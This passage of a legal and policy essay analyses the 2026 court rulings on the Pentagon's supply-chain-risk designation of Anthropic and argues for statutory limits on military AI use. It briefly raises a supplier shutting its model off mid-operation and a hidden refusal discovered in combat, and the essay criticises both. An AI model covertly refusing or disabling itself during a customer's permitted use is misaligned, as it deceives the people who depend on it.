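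| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao; Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at the end of the statute's list | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |

Lin held that § 3252 is about covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on a contract term, and she found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would poison its models. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no real discussion of milder measures, such as buying another product.

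The timing also weakened the department's case. Michael's four-page memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Two weeks later he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but he dropped the claim in his next declaration a week after that. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, after the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

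The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design and operation, and that the word does not require a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant because the definition depended on what the company did. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

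On the First Amendment, however, the two courts disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism. The majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Different statutory wording cannot explain this disagreement. Hegseth's announcement contains evidence for both readings, since he complains in it about restricted access to the models and about "sanctimonious rhetoric".

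Henderson thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. Congress, she wrote, meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not intended contractors to choose between obeying the secretary and risking a label as a national security threat. (At least one published case summary reports her view backwards and has her agreeing that Anthropic met the definition.)

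The majority reasonably says that "any person" is wider than "an adversary", since a failure in a navy's missile defence does the same harm whatever the supplier's motives. But its reading of "manipulate" is too broad, because every creator shapes its model by training and practically every commercial model refuses some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. The statute requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Those conditions protect suppliers only if courts examine them closely, and this court dealt with the second one quickly.

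The department can stop buying Claude, but it may not know which contractors have built Claude into the tools they sell to the department. A formal order makes contractors find out and report whether their tools use Claude, which is a better argument for an order than the fear of sabotage. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem.

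Both rulings leave the department free to choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

The ruling could matter well beyond the armed forces, because other federal agencies have the same statutory power. If a face recognition company trained its software to reject images taken at protests, as some accounts of a creator's duties would recommend, a federal police agency could now argue that the company had "manipulated" the product. According to MeriTalk, seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in a brief on 20 October, writing that no company could keep a promise to develop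 AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reports for Law360 that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The petition was still pending in late November.

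Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's request has a better chance than most because one judge dissented, a ruling in California conflicts with this one, and the case raises an unsettled question about a fairly new statute. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

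The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record. The record also shows that the department's own version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

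### Would legislation be better than private limits?

A statute would have advantages over a clause in one company's contract. It would bind the department whichever supplier it used, whereas Anthropic's refusal mainly sent the department to its competitors. Elected representatives would have voted on it, and people with security clearances, such as congressional staff and inspectors general, could check whether officials obeyed it, which Anthropic could never do.

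The main difficulty with setting limits by law is getting Congress to pass one. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to get. The Senate never passed it. Congress has required the Defense Department to report any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 30 days, but the department can change the directive without Congress's consent.

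Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" means whatever the government's lawyers believe is lawful, and they may keep their reasoning secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. A closed surveillance court repeatedly approved the programme. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. Congress then ended the bulk collection, but a supplier that had agreed in 2010 to all lawful uses would have had no contractual ground to refuse to help.

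Private limits are therefore defensible as a stopgap if they are few, public, agreed before the customer comes to depend on the tool, and applied to kinds of use rather than individual operations. A supplier that withdraws should also give the customer time to replace the tool. Anthropic's two restrictions come close to meeting these conditions, though its definition of mass surveillance needed more work. An arrangement for officers to phone the company during an operation would not meet them, and neither would a hidden refusal that the customer discovers in combat.

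Congress could set both limits in law without copying Anthropic's wording. For weapons, it could require a person to approve each attack that might kill someone. It could exempt defences against fast or massed attacks but make the department report every use of the exemption. For surveillance, it could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build a profile of an American from purchased data. Either law would also need to require tamper-proof logs that an inspector general can read.
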